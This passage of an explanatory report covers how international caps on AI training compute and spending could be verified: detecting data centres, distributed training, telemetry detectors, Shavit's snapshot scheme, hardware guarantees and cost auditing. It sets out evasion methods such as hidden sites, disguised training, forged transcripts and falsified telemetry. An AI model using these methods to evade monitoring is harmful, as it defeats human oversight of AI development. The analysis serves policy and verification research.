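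A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can be cooled by air-cooled units of the kind found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container and needs no more outdoor equipment than many shops have. Aircraft could take sharper pictures, but these would still show only the outside, and a suspicious government can close its airspace.

The best available test of these limits is a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to judge whether a site is a data centre. It identified every data centre in the sample above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones.

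Four misses are very little evidence, because a program that found half of all small data centres would miss four in a row one time in 16. None of the four was between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the test doesn't show where in that range detection begins to fail. The 10 MW line gets more support from engineering, because large cooling towers only become economic at around 5 to 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many larger sites the sample contained, or how often the program mistook other buildings for data centres. In a search of a whole country, even a low rate of such mistakes could give inspectors thousands of buildings to visit.

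The paper acknowledges that its limit depends on a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and colleagues are somewhat more optimistic. They think agencies can probably find sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about sites of 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100.

A limit in megawatts also allows more computing power as chips become more efficient. Epoch AI projects that the Omaha site will reach 904,000 H100-equivalents in 2028 with 395 MW. A 10 MW site would have about 8,400 H100-equivalents at Omaha's present ratio of power to computing, and about 23,000 at the 2028 ratio.

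Infrared cameras can also help find data centres, because a data centre that runs day and night stays at a steadier temperature than most buildings. But according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others and may confuse both with factories. Images are therefore most useful for deciding where to send inspectors, which is how the IAEA already uses them in nuclear inspection.

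All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten say, inspectors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult to conceal. An underground site shows no cooling towers. Vibration sensors can detect activity below ground, but they must be placed near the suspected site, so they are more useful for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) likewise predicts that underwater or otherwise well-hidden sites with strict secrecy would be hard to find through inspections and images. It suggests also asking the suppliers of specialised data centre equipment, since a hidden site needs much more than chips.

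### Electricity records, money and informants

Satellites are among what arms control calls national technical means, methods a state can use without the inspected state's consent. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the first few nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union relied only on these methods for verification. Wasil and colleagues use the term broadly, to include electricity use, customs records, financial transactions and whistleblowers.

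A large data centre's need for electricity can help reveal it. An H100 alone draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, and a site with 100,000 of them needs around 100 MW including its other equipment. Supplying that much normally takes large transmission lines, which satellites can see. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every aluminium smelter and desalination plant, which also use a lot of power, to make sure nobody has turned one into a data centre.

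A steady 10 MW load also stands out in a power company's records, but it doesn't prove that a site runs AI. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, and paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals also run around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Inspectors could visit that many, but they would have far more trouble with the 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, the power draw of a site with 100 H100-equivalents. Those sites would be especially hard to pick out because millions of ordinary American businesses draw a similar amount of power.

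Wasil and colleagues add that if inspectors can measure the energy going into a data centre, they can estimate how many FLOP it performs. They compare this to how economists have used China's electricity consumption to question its official growth figures. The estimate would be rough, and they expect it to catch only large violations. It also depends on the power company's cooperation, and an operator with its own generators may not appear in the company's records.

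Purchases also leave traces. In 2025, 10,000 H100s cost about $260 million at Epoch AI's price per chip, or about $310 million at Scher and colleagues' price. Banks could report unusual purchases of AI hardware, as they do suspected money laundering, and customs officers could check whether a country is importing more chips than its declared data centres need. The US State Department's Blue Lantern programme already checks buyers of exported weapons before and after delivery. However, shell companies can disguise who is buying, and chips made domestically don't pass through customs.

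Technicians, suppliers and neighbours may also notice an undeclared site, even if its owner has hidden the building well. As evidence that rewards for informants can work, Wasil and colleagues cite three people who revealed that Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion a day of its customers' money. The bank paid a $415 million settlement, and the informants shared $83 million. Secret military projects are harder to expose this way, because a state can cut their staff off from the outside world. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly interview employees in person, but inspectors can only interview people they know about and can reach.

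Each of these methods can catch some sites that the others miss. A building that looks normal from above may use a suspicious amount of power, and a site with its own generator still needs technicians. But a smaller site needs less power, less money and fewer people, so most of the clues get weaker together. Combining methods should help a good deal in finding a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but much less in finding one with 100.

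### How long a hidden site would need

Whether these gaps matter depends on how quickly a hidden site could exceed the cap. The table shows how long sites of three sizes would take to exceed it at 50% utilisation. The shorter time in each cell is for 8-bit arithmetic and the longer for 16-bit.

| Hidden site | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 12–23 days | 4–8 months | 3.2–6.4 years |
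| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 28–56 hours | 12–23 days | 4–8 months |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 3–6 hours | 28–56 hours | 12–23 days |

A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could exceed MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in two or three weeks, and satellites probably wouldn't see it. Inspectors would be unlikely to find such a site in time, so they would have to prevent it from being set up. A cap of 10^26 FLOP is much easier to police. That same site would need years to exceed it, and a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, about the size that satellites can find, would need several months. Even a site with 100,000 would need four to eight months to exceed the cap of 10^27 FLOP in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*.

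A hidden project would usually need more time than the table shows, because developers run many experiments before the final run. A violator could avoid some of that work by copying or stealing a training recipe that already works. More efficient chips would also shorten the training run. A 10 MW site with the computing power implied by Epoch AI's 2028 projection could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 50 to 100 days.

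The higher caps are also easier to police only because they allow more compute. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a run that needs a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents today would need only 1,000 in about two years. If they become six times as efficient each year, the same drop would take about 15 months. A dangerous model that now requires a data centre visible to satellites could therefore fairly soon be trained at a site too small for them to detect, whatever cap the treaty sets.

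### Training spread over many small sites

A violator might also try to train without a large site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training across several large data centres from training across many small clusters. Inspectors can deal with most of the first problem by finding and monitoring the large data centres, but training across small clusters could let a violator use chips that nobody had to declare.

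MIRI's draft treaty already forbade linking small clusters to exceed its limits. It also treated chips as one cluster if the connection between them was faster than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than almost any home internet connection. Developers normally use much faster links for training, and consumer connections had seemed too slow to be practical.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reports that this definition left a gap. The author reviewed published experiments and built a simulator to predict the quality of models trained across many clusters on a large scale. He concluded that a violator could feasibly train this way while keeping each cluster below the limit. If inspectors found one cluster, its owner could deny that it was part of a larger operation.

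MIRI responded by adding a limit on memory. A cluster is now covered if it has more computing power than 16 H100s or more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips. Sixteen H100s, at 80 GB each, have exactly 1,280 GB, so the new limit makes no difference to a cluster of H100s. But it reduces how many chips with more memory an owner can keep in one place without declaring them.

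According to MIRI, the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on undeclared clusters and would require five times as many clusters. These results come from a simulation that extrapolates from small experiments to an untested scale. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* describes it as an open question whether methods that need little communication can match ordinary frontier training, so the threat may be smaller than MIRI's simulator suggests, though it may grow as the methods improve.

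Doubling the cost wouldn't stop a determined state, and MIRI relies more on the chance of discovery. A violator would need tens of thousands of sites and technicians to visit them, and any technician could report the project. Inspecting one site might reveal its links to others. MIRI also expects the initial search to leave few undeclared chips for a violator to use, and thinks such a project is highly unlikely to stay secret.

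The argument about people is convincing for a network of that size. At ten chips per site, the network would also need hundreds of thousands of chips, a large part of the million or so that Koopmanschap and Barten leave unaccounted for. But the assumption that few chips would remain undeclared is weaker in the early years, because the draft allows two years to find the smallest covered clusters and doesn't require anyone to declare clusters below the limit.

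A run only slightly above the 10^24 ceiling would need far fewer sites than a frontier-scale one, and fewer people would be in a position to report it. Graphics cards in ordinary computers add to the uncertainty, because nobody has a precise estimate of how much computing power a developer could pool from them. Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their analysis. If a developer could pool enough of these cards to train a dangerous model, a registry of AI chips would miss them, and Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor people's own computers or should try to.

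## Checking what declared chips are used for

After inspectors find a data centre and count its chips, they still have to check what the chips are computing. An H100 can be used to train a new model one week and to run an existing one for customers (inference) the next, and both jobs use the same basic arithmetic. Workload verification means checking that declared chips do only permitted work, such as inference, and not a large training run.

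Inspectors could check how chips are used by reading all the code that runs in the data centre, but developers would object. Their code, training data and models' weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are their most valuable secrets, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments might one day guard this information as closely as the locations of nuclear weapons. Most research therefore aims to show how chips were used without revealing these secrets. The methods also have to work even if the operator is a state with skilled hackers and full control of the building.

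### Shavit's scheme for checking training runs

Many later proposals build on the scheme in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). A large model doesn't fit into one chip's memory, so developers divide its weights among many chips, and each chip's share changes with every training step. In the scheme's first step, a chip's firmware, or built-in control software, would pause the work at random moments and copy that chip's share to the developer's own storage. It would also compute a hash of the share, a short fingerprint that practically no other data could produce, and either keep it on the chip or send it to a server that the inspectors trust. The moments have to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could load fake weights just before each copy.

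The developer keeps a transcript of every training run. It contains the settings, the random seed, the training data in order of use, and checkpoints, which are copies of the whole model saved at regular intervals. The developer gives the inspectors hashes of the transcript, so that it can't change the transcript later without their noticing.

The inspectors then choose chips at random and either visit them or have the servers brought to a neutral site. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. For every hash, the developer must produce a transcript that explains the logged weights.

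To test a transcript, the inspectors pick a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. They load the earlier one, repeat the training steps on the recorded data, and compare the result with the later one. Small differences in how the hardware computes mean that the two never match perfectly, so the test is

distance between recorded and recomputed checkpoint < ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. This takes far less compute than repeating the whole run. It happens on a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, so the inspectors learn only the outcome. On the same cluster they can run programs that add up the FLOP in the transcript or test the finished model, which makes the scheme useful for capability limits as well as compute caps.

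Its main weakness is that nobody has proved that a developer can't forge a transcript. The re-running test comes from research on how to prove who trained a model, and later researchers found ways to fool it. Inspectors face a harder problem, because the developer knows the real transcript and may be willing to use more compute on the forgery than on the forbidden run.

Shavit suggests some defences. Every run would have to start from weights generated by a known random procedure, so a developer could not present one long run as several short ones. The developer would also commit to its data and settings before training, when it can't yet know which weights the chips will log. Inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does.

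AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way to tell whether a chip is training a neural network. Until someone finds one, some chips would have to be exempt from logging. Older chips may lack the necessary security features. The developer also has to store each checkpoint, which can take up terabytes, until the inspectors have finished.

### How many chips inspectors would have to sample

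One incriminating snapshot is enough, so inspectors don't need to check every chip. Suppose an operator has C chips that each perform a FLOP a day, and a forbidden run takes H FLOP over T days. The run then occupies at least H/(aT) chips. If each chip logs f snapshots a day on average, the chance that it logs at least one in a monitoring period of T_m days is 1 − e^(−f·T_m). A randomly chosen chip therefore gives the run away with probability

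q = H/(aTC) × (1 − e^(−f·T_m)).

To catch the run with probability p, the number of chips to check in each monitoring period is at least

s = [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q)] × T_m/T.

In one of Shavit's examples, an operator with 100,000 H100s carries out a training run of 9.9×10^24 FLOP. He assumes that the chips work at full speed (10^15 FLOP/s) and log a snapshot every ten days on average, and that inspections take place every 30 days. Spread over a year, the run needs 314 chips, or 0.31% of the total, and each has a 95% chance of logging a snapshot in a given month. Checking one chip at random therefore has about a 0.3% chance of exposing the run, and 771 checks a year, or roughly 63 a month, have a 90% chance. Finishing the run sooner requires using more chips at once, so the number of checks needed per year hardly changes.

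Several operators could each contribute a few chips to a joint training run. To rule this out, inspectors would have to sample all the world's chips as if they had a single owner. The table applies Shavit's formula and assumptions to three caps. Its worldwide figures treat the roughly 20 million AI chips the largest designers had shipped by late 2025 as H100s, and assume one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year.

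| Cap | Checks a year for 100,000 H100s | Checks a year worldwide | Inspectors worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 7,600 | 1.5 million | 1,500 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 760 | 150,000 | 150 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 75 | 15,000 | 15 |

The higher caps would need an inspectorate comparable in size to the IAEA's, which had 280 inspectors in 2021. But the number of checks rises in proportion to the world's total computing power. If that total grows 2.6-fold a year for two more years, a cap of 10^25 FLOP will need about a million checks a year.

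With this formula, Shavit guarantees detection only for runs that reach twice the cap. A snapshot taken before a run reaches the cap doesn't prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped there. To catch a run at the cap itself, inspectors would have to set H at half the cap and check about twice as many chips.

### Re-running declared work and accounting for the rest

Inspectors can check inference in a similar way, by running a sample of the same queries through the declared model and comparing the outputs. In either case, a successful test proves only that the declared job took place. To rule out a secret job on the same chips, inspectors must add up the chip time that all the verified jobs needed and compare it with the chip time available. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting.

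The two totals are hard to reconcile because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A run that counts as 10^25 FLOP on paper may take 1.5×10^25. A developer could falsely claim to have repeated calculations and use the chip time for something else.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and co-authors, suggests comparing the declarations with measurements from separate sensors, such as power meters. If a secret job shares the chips, the declared work will seem unusually slow, or the chips will draw more power than that work should need. To use this evidence, inspectors need to predict the best possible speed and the power use of any job on any cluster, which the paper lists as an unsolved research problem.

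Small errors can also leave a lot of compute unaccounted for. At 50% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform about 1.6×10^27 FLOP in a year. If inspectors accounted for 99% of that, the rest would be enough for about 16 training runs at MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, but less than a sixth of a run at 10^26. Baker et al. conclude that external measurements work best where a small amount of undeclared computing does little harm. They expect this mainly in the early years of an agreement, before better methods make small amounts of compute more dangerous.

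### Limiting the connections between servers

Inspectors could instead make large training runs impractical on chips meant for inference. In large-scale training, groups of chips work on different data and constantly exchange gradients, the corrections each group calculates for the model's weights, whereas groups of chips serving customers need to exchange little except text. An operator could therefore divide a data centre into "pods" of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and only a very slow link to everything outside it.

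For example, a model with 100 billion weights has about 200 GB of gradients when they are stored as 16-bit numbers. Sending them once over a 1 MB per second link takes more than two days, and a training run needs many thousands of such exchanges. The same link can carry well over 100,000 tokens of text per second.

Inspectors would check the networking equipment and install cameras to make sure nobody changed it. They wouldn't see any code. If the limit holds, the chips in a pod can't have taken part in a larger training run of the usual kind, whatever they were computing. This avoids most of the difficulties of compute accounting, and Scher and Thiergart consider it one of the best options if governments need verification soon.

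Bandwidth limits could also block legitimate services that send images or video. Methods for training across scattered clusters exchange less data, which could weaken the limits. A pod can also train a model on its own. At 50% utilisation, a pod of 128 H100s would need about six months to reach 10^24 FLOP, but 50 years to reach 10^26. It could reach MIRI's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training in 18 days. Bandwidth limits are therefore much more useful for enforcing a cap near the frontier than one far below it.

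Chips that can only do inference would serve a similar purpose. Some existing chips specialise in inference, but owners could probably adapt several of them for training easily, so manufacturers would have to make future versions deliberately bad at training.

### Telling training from inference by telemetry

AI chips already measure their own power draw, temperature, memory use and data traffic. Operators can read these figures, known as telemetry, every second without slowing the work, and the figures contain no code, data or weights. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether telemetry is enough to recognise training.

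The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop graphics chip to the B200 used in data centres. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as cryptocurrency mining and video processing. The researchers used half-minute samples from the runs to train a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees.

The program judged 98.2% of the samples correctly. It missed about 1% of training and mistook 3% of other work for training. At that rate, about 3,000 chips in a data centre with 100,000 would wrongly appear to be training at any given time. Inspectors could reduce these false alarms by looking for suspicious readings on many chips over several weeks, the pattern a large training run would produce.

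The researchers then alternated between disguising training and improving the detector for five rounds. Their disguises included varying the chip's workload, using little memory, imitating cryptocurrency mining and mixing training with inference. The detector rarely caught some disguises, and always missed one, when it had no examples of them to learn from. It caught every disguise it had learned from examples.

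Real inspectors would also face disguises they hadn't seen, so the researchers withheld each of the 20 families of disguises from the detector's training in turn. The detector still recognised the withheld family 92% of the time on average. It did worst against an opponent who had a copy of its previous version and trained only when that copy flagged nothing. Even after learning from similar attacks, it caught 87% of cases where the opponent trained a whole model, and 43% where the opponent trained only a small addition to an existing model.

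Disguised training across several chips was easier to detect, at 99.6% or better, because the traffic between the chips gave further clues. This is encouraging for large runs, but the experiments never used more than eight chips in one machine, while frontier runs use tens of thousands. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* also tests power readings on a single chip. Rahman and Tajdari did not try disguises that rewrite the low-level code on the chip, or test chips from companies other than Nvidia.

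Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as inference on one, and therefore more energy. Some argue that this difference helps an inspector tell training from inference. But an inspector who doesn't know how many tokens the chips processed can't use the ratio directly. A developer could train on one batch of text and claim to have processed three times as many tokens serving customers.

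The results also depend on genuine readings, and an operator who controls the software could report false ones. Rahman and Tajdari say the detector would need a tamper-resistant connection to the chip's sensors, signed data and proof that nobody had altered the monitoring software. External meters can add evidence. When the researchers put a cheap power meter on one of their computers, it exposed some disguises because they made the computer's main processor work unusually hard. For cases where inspectors can trust neither the chip nor the computer around it, *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores a way to infer how heavily the chip is in use from the timing of test computations and memory access.

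In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected a state to be able to fool such detectors, for example by making training about 20% slower. They suggest letting inspectors read the code briefly while recording the normal readings for each approved job. Inspectors would then look at the code again only if the readings changed a lot. The 2026 experiments make detection look more promising, but they tested it against two researchers with about 117 hours of chip time, not against a government. Even a perfect detector would show only that chips were being used for training, and inspectors would still have to find out how large the run was.

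### When training consists largely of inference

Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between training and inference much less useful. The model has to attempt many tasks before a developer can reward it for good results. Producing these attempts is inference, which can take most of the compute and can run on separate chips from those that update the weights. A detector that labelled the chips producing the attempts "inference" would be correct, even though they were contributing to a training run.

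Rahman and Tajdari don't describe any reinforcement learning workloads. Their closest test mixed training with 2 to 20 times as much inference on the same chip. The detector caught 87% of these cases when it hadn't been trained on the method, but this is weak evidence of how well it would detect chips that only generate attempts for reinforcement learning.

Shavit acknowledges a related gap in his scheme. A developer can't commit to its training data in advance if the model generates the data during training. Inspectors could still re-run recorded segments, but they would lose one of the main defences against forged transcripts.

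Slow links between pods would help somewhat. The attempts are text, so they could leave a pod easily, but the pod would also need regular updates of the model. At 1 MB per second, each new copy of a model with 100 billion weights would take more than two days to arrive, which would slow reinforcement learning that relies on frequent updates. A developer could still generate a large set of attempts with one version of the model and train on them elsewhere.

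A rule could count the inference used to produce any training data as part of the training run, as the EU's AI Act already does for synthetic data. Inspectors would then have to trace where a model's outputs went as well as how the chips produced them. If the developer had hundreds of millions of users, inspectors would have to separate use by real customers from use for the developer's own research and use by outside firms working on its behalf.

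### Secure enclaves and signed records

A secure enclave is a protected environment on a chip that runs only approved code and hides the data even from the computer's owner. It depends on secure boot, which prevents the chip from starting with unapproved system software. The chip can then attest to what it has done by signing a record with a secret key that its owner can't read. Such a record could show that particular code and data produced a model, or that a particular model generated a given answer.

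Enclaves also let two parties combine secret inputs. A developer could supply a model, an inspector could supply tests, and the enclave would release only the results. The UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential evaluations of this kind with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Developers have also released a limited open-source tool that certifies how a model was trained.

Signed records could give inspectors the most precise evidence, because inspectors wouldn't have to infer the work from power use or traffic. But a record of one permitted job doesn't rule out others, so the chip's software would also have to prevent anyone from running jobs without a record or deleting records afterwards.

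All this requires very secure chips, and today's probably couldn't withstand attacks by a state. Baker and his co-authors report that individual researchers with small budgets have broken leading companies' security features. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's relevant technologies. The United States and China would also each have reason to suspect hidden features in chips the other had designed or made.

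Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in finished hardware. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each, for example, would cost $120 billion. Physical inspections offer some protection because, as Shavit points out, most attacks on the hardware damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide.

### Devices and licences that control chips

Separate devices avoid some of these problems, because both sides can agree on a simple design, take apart a random sample and attach the rest to existing chips. A network tap, for example, records part of the data passing between chips or servers so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. Taps could reveal an undeclared job, but only if the traffic is unencrypted or the operator shares the key. The fastest links are often built into the chip package, so recording everything would require new hardware.

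Other devices would restrict chips as well as monitor them. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof box with a small supervising processor. According to Al Ramiah and colleagues, this processor would monitor every instruction and data transfer, and could count FLOP or limit the size of a dataset. In some designs, opening the box would destroy the chip.

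Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned a three-part study of the idea. The first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), is an overview. The second, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), covers changes to existing chips as well as new designs. One option is to repurpose the network controller that connects a server to others. "Flexible" means that the parties could change the rules later without replacing the hardware, which would be valuable for a cap that has to fall as methods improve.

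An offline licence is simpler. It lets a chip work for a set time or a set number of operations, after which the chip needs a new licence from a regulator. A chip diverted to a secret site would stop working when its licence ran out, unless someone removed the lock. However, a licence doesn't show what the chip is doing, so the regulator needs other evidence before renewing it.

Both mechanisms would give someone the power to switch off another country's AI chips. Requiring several parties to approve any shutdown would reduce the danger of abuse. Alternatively, a country could issue its own licences from a few designated chips under observation. Foreign inspectors would then know about every licence but could not refuse one.

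### Six layers of verification

Because each technical method has weaknesses, Baker and his co-authors recommend combining several. They describe six largely independent layers, any of which could in principle check compliance with a whole agreement if governments implemented it fully.

| Layer | Evidence for inspectors | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of the chips' work | Flaws in the chips and distrust of their makers |
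| Network taps | Samples of the data between chips | Encryption, and links that are hard to tap |
| Physical sensors | Power use and similar readings, with re-runs on a trusted cluster | Imprecision and forged transcripts |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Few or very loyal participants |
| Interviews | Contradictions and mistakes in staff accounts | Staff who lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages and hacking | Uncertain results that are hard to show to others |

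Each layer would also make the others harder to get around. An operator trying to defeat the chips' security features would need engineers to find a flaw or alter the hardware, and any of them might report it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models, without counting many of the people who build and maintain data centres.

Still, the layers aren't completely independent, because a state could weaken the last three together by using a small, closely watched team. The framework is also designed for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A run at MIRI's ceiling is much smaller, so even six working layers might fail to detect violations of a cap that low.

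### What is ready now

Governments could start whistleblower programmes and interviews with little preparation. Baker and his co-authors expect that operators will be able to get around the technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress. They found that most of the specific problems were receiving little or no work in early 2025. The table gives Scher and Thiergart's estimates of how long several methods would take to develop, and their ratings of how feasible each one is. The estimates date from November 2024 and assume strong political support.

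| Method | Time needed | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Switching chips off | Under 1 year | High |
| Registers of what chips are used for | Under 1 year | High |
| Bandwidth limits between pods | Under 1 year | High |
| Telemetry checked against known code | Under 2 years | High |
| Seals, cameras and other signs of tampering | 1–5 years | High |
| Inference-only chips | 1–4 years | Medium |
| Re-running parts of declared work | 1–5 years | Medium |
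| FlexHEG | 2–5 years | Medium |

These are development times, not predictions of when the methods will be available. Two years have passed, but a method that needs two years of work isn't ready if hardly anyone has worked on it. In mid-2025, Al Ramiah and colleagues still described FlexHEGs as conceptual. Research grants for FlexHEGs totaled $4.1 million in 2024, enough to buy about 160 H100s at 2025 prices. Funders announced another $2–10 million for hardware-enabled mechanisms in 2025.

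Telemetry has advanced further, since Rahman and Tajdari have built a working detector and published the code for their test workloads. They describe the remaining question as one of hardware security, because inspectors still need readings that the operator can't falsify. They cite designs for such protection, but their experiments assume it exists. A cloud company could use the detector sooner to monitor its customers' workloads, because the company controls the machines and customers can't alter the readings as easily.

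Baker and his co-authors want pilot projects first, then attempts by leading security experts to break the systems, and only then mass production. Large-scale use could require millions of devices if every chip needs its own sensor or network tap. Governments could use fewer, such as one per server rack, if they accepted less precise results.

### Inspectors on site and chips switched off

If governments wanted a cap before the technology was ready, they could give inspectors more access instead. Resident inspectors could read the code that runs on the largest clusters, which needs no new hardware. The operator would have to trust them with its secrets. To reduce that risk, Scher and Thiergart suggest using a neutral party, or inspectors who live on site and have limited contact with their home country. Inspectors would still struggle to confirm that the chips were running the code they had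 been shown.

If inspectors couldn't check some chips in time, the remaining option is to switch them off. Inspectors could confirm the shutdown by checking the main power supply, the backup generators and perhaps the building's heat. A shutdown is much harder to fake than a training transcript and reveals nothing about the developer's models. But users would lose the services that ran on those chips, and any hospital or bank system in the same building might lose power. Scher and Thiergart therefore see shutdowns as a measure for emergencies or transitions, and advise keeping AI chips separate from other important computers.

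A partial shutdown would help much less under a low cap than under a high one. If an operator with 100,000 H100s switched off 90% of them, the remaining 10,000 would need months to reach 10^26 FLOP but a few days to reach 10^24. Under MIRI's ceiling of 10^24, inspectors would have to monitor the remaining chips almost continuously or have the operator switch them off too.

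## Measuring and auditing what a company spends on training

Inspectors would enforce a compute cap mainly by examining chips, and a spending limit mainly by examining company accounts. Large companies already keep detailed accounts and pay outside auditors to check them, so a spending limit could build on existing practice. But ordinary accounts don't show the total cost of training a particular model. A developer buys chips for many purposes, employs researchers who work on several models at once, and may get computing time from an investor at a discount. A limit of $100 million would therefore need rules for which of these costs count and how to price them.

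### Which costs count

The narrowest definition of training spending covers only the chip time of the final training run. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) also estimated the full cost of developing four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. Based on limited evidence, they estimated that the whole project, including experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning, used 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run. The multiple may be higher today, since much of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments in 2024.

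If a limit covers only the final training run, a developer can shift work into earlier runs and label them experiments. Extending the limit to experiments would require auditors to decide which model each one was for. Many experiments serve several models or none, so a limit on a company's total research spending would be easier to audit than a limit per model.

Staff are also a large expense. In the four projects, research staff accounted for 29–49% of the total cost including their shares in the company, and 19–33% without the shares. These estimates rely on guesses about how much time each listed contributor spent on a model, ranging from 5% to 80% of a full-time job. An auditor could demand time records, but the company would have a reason to record staff time under other projects. If the limit counts shares at their current value, a rise in the share price can push a company over the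 limit even if it hires no one, but leaving shares out lets the company avoid the limit by paying its researchers in shares.

A developer can get training data from a publisher, from people paid to write and grade examples, or from its own models. Data from its own models has no invoice, so an auditor could price it at the cost of the electricity, the cost of the chips, or what customers would pay for the same output, and these are very different amounts.

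Chip time has a similar problem when the supplier is also an investor. Microsoft provided part of its investment in OpenAI as cloud credits, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic while renting it chips. Auditors could ignore the agreed price and substitute a market price, as tax authorities do for sales between two branches of one company. That works well for ordinary goods, but very few customers buy computing on the scale of a frontier developer, so auditors would have few comparable deals. Google also designs its own chips, and Cottier and colleagues had to estimate what those cost to make. Leaving Google's chips out of their data raised the estimated growth in training costs from 2.4-fold to about threefold a year.

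Finally, auditors need to know whose spending to count. A developer could have a subsidiary run its experiments or a partner generate data for it, so the limit would have to cover the whole corporate group and probably some of its contractors.

### One training run at several prices

Honest figures for the cost of training the same model can differ widely. Cottier and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's final training run for GPT-4 cost $40 million in energy and lost hardware value, but that the hardware cost $800 million to acquire. CNAS cites Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI spent $100 million to train the model, a figure that may include earlier experiments.

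The same spread appears in a simple example. A run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s, at 50% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, takes about 56 million chip-hours. Its cost is then

cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour.

The table uses 2025 prices. Cloud companies then listed H100s at about $2 to $7 an hour, commonly $3. An H100 bought for $26,000 costs 74 cents an hour over four years of continuous use. The table adds servers and networking in the average proportions that Cottier and colleagues found, which roughly doubles the cost. The electricity figure is based on an assumed 1 kW per chip, including cooling and other equipment, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, close to the average American industrial price.

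| How the auditor prices the run | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | Largest run within a $100 million limit |
|---|---|---|
| Buying 23,400 chips for a 100-day run | $610 million | 1.6×10^25 FLOP |
| Cloud rental at $7 an hour | $390 million | 2.5×10^25 FLOP |
| Cloud rental at $3 an hour | $170 million | 5.9×10^25 FLOP |
| Depreciation of chips, servers and network | $85 million | 1.2×10^26 FLOP |
| Depreciation of chips alone | $42 million | 2.4×10^26 FLOP |
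| Electricity alone | $4.5 million | 2.2×10^27 FLOP |

Rental at $3 costs twice as much as full depreciation, which matches the average gap Cottier and colleagues found between the two methods. The cloud company's profit, buildings and idle time account for part of the difference. Rental costs four times as much as the depreciation of the chips alone. A company that persuaded its auditors to count only chip depreciation would gain as much as about five years of better chips would give it under a frozen budget.

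Even depreciation has no single value. Spreading the price of the chips over six years instead of four lowers the cost of the run from $42 million to $28 million. Cottier and colleagues use a curve instead of equal yearly amounts, because a chip loses the most value while it is new:

cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32.

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the yearly rate at which hardware loses value as better chips appear. By this formula, the chips for the example run cost $54 million if the H100s are new and $28 million if they are two years old. If a company instead writes off its chips in equal yearly amounts over four years, a five-year-old chip that still trains models adds nothing to the chip cost in its accounts.

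A regulator can avoid most of these choices by multiplying chip-hours by one official price, regardless of what the company paid. Discounts, credits and depreciation then no longer affect the total. But the auditor must still count chip-hours, and the dollar limit becomes a compute limit that changes every year with the official price.

### Cost tests in California and New York

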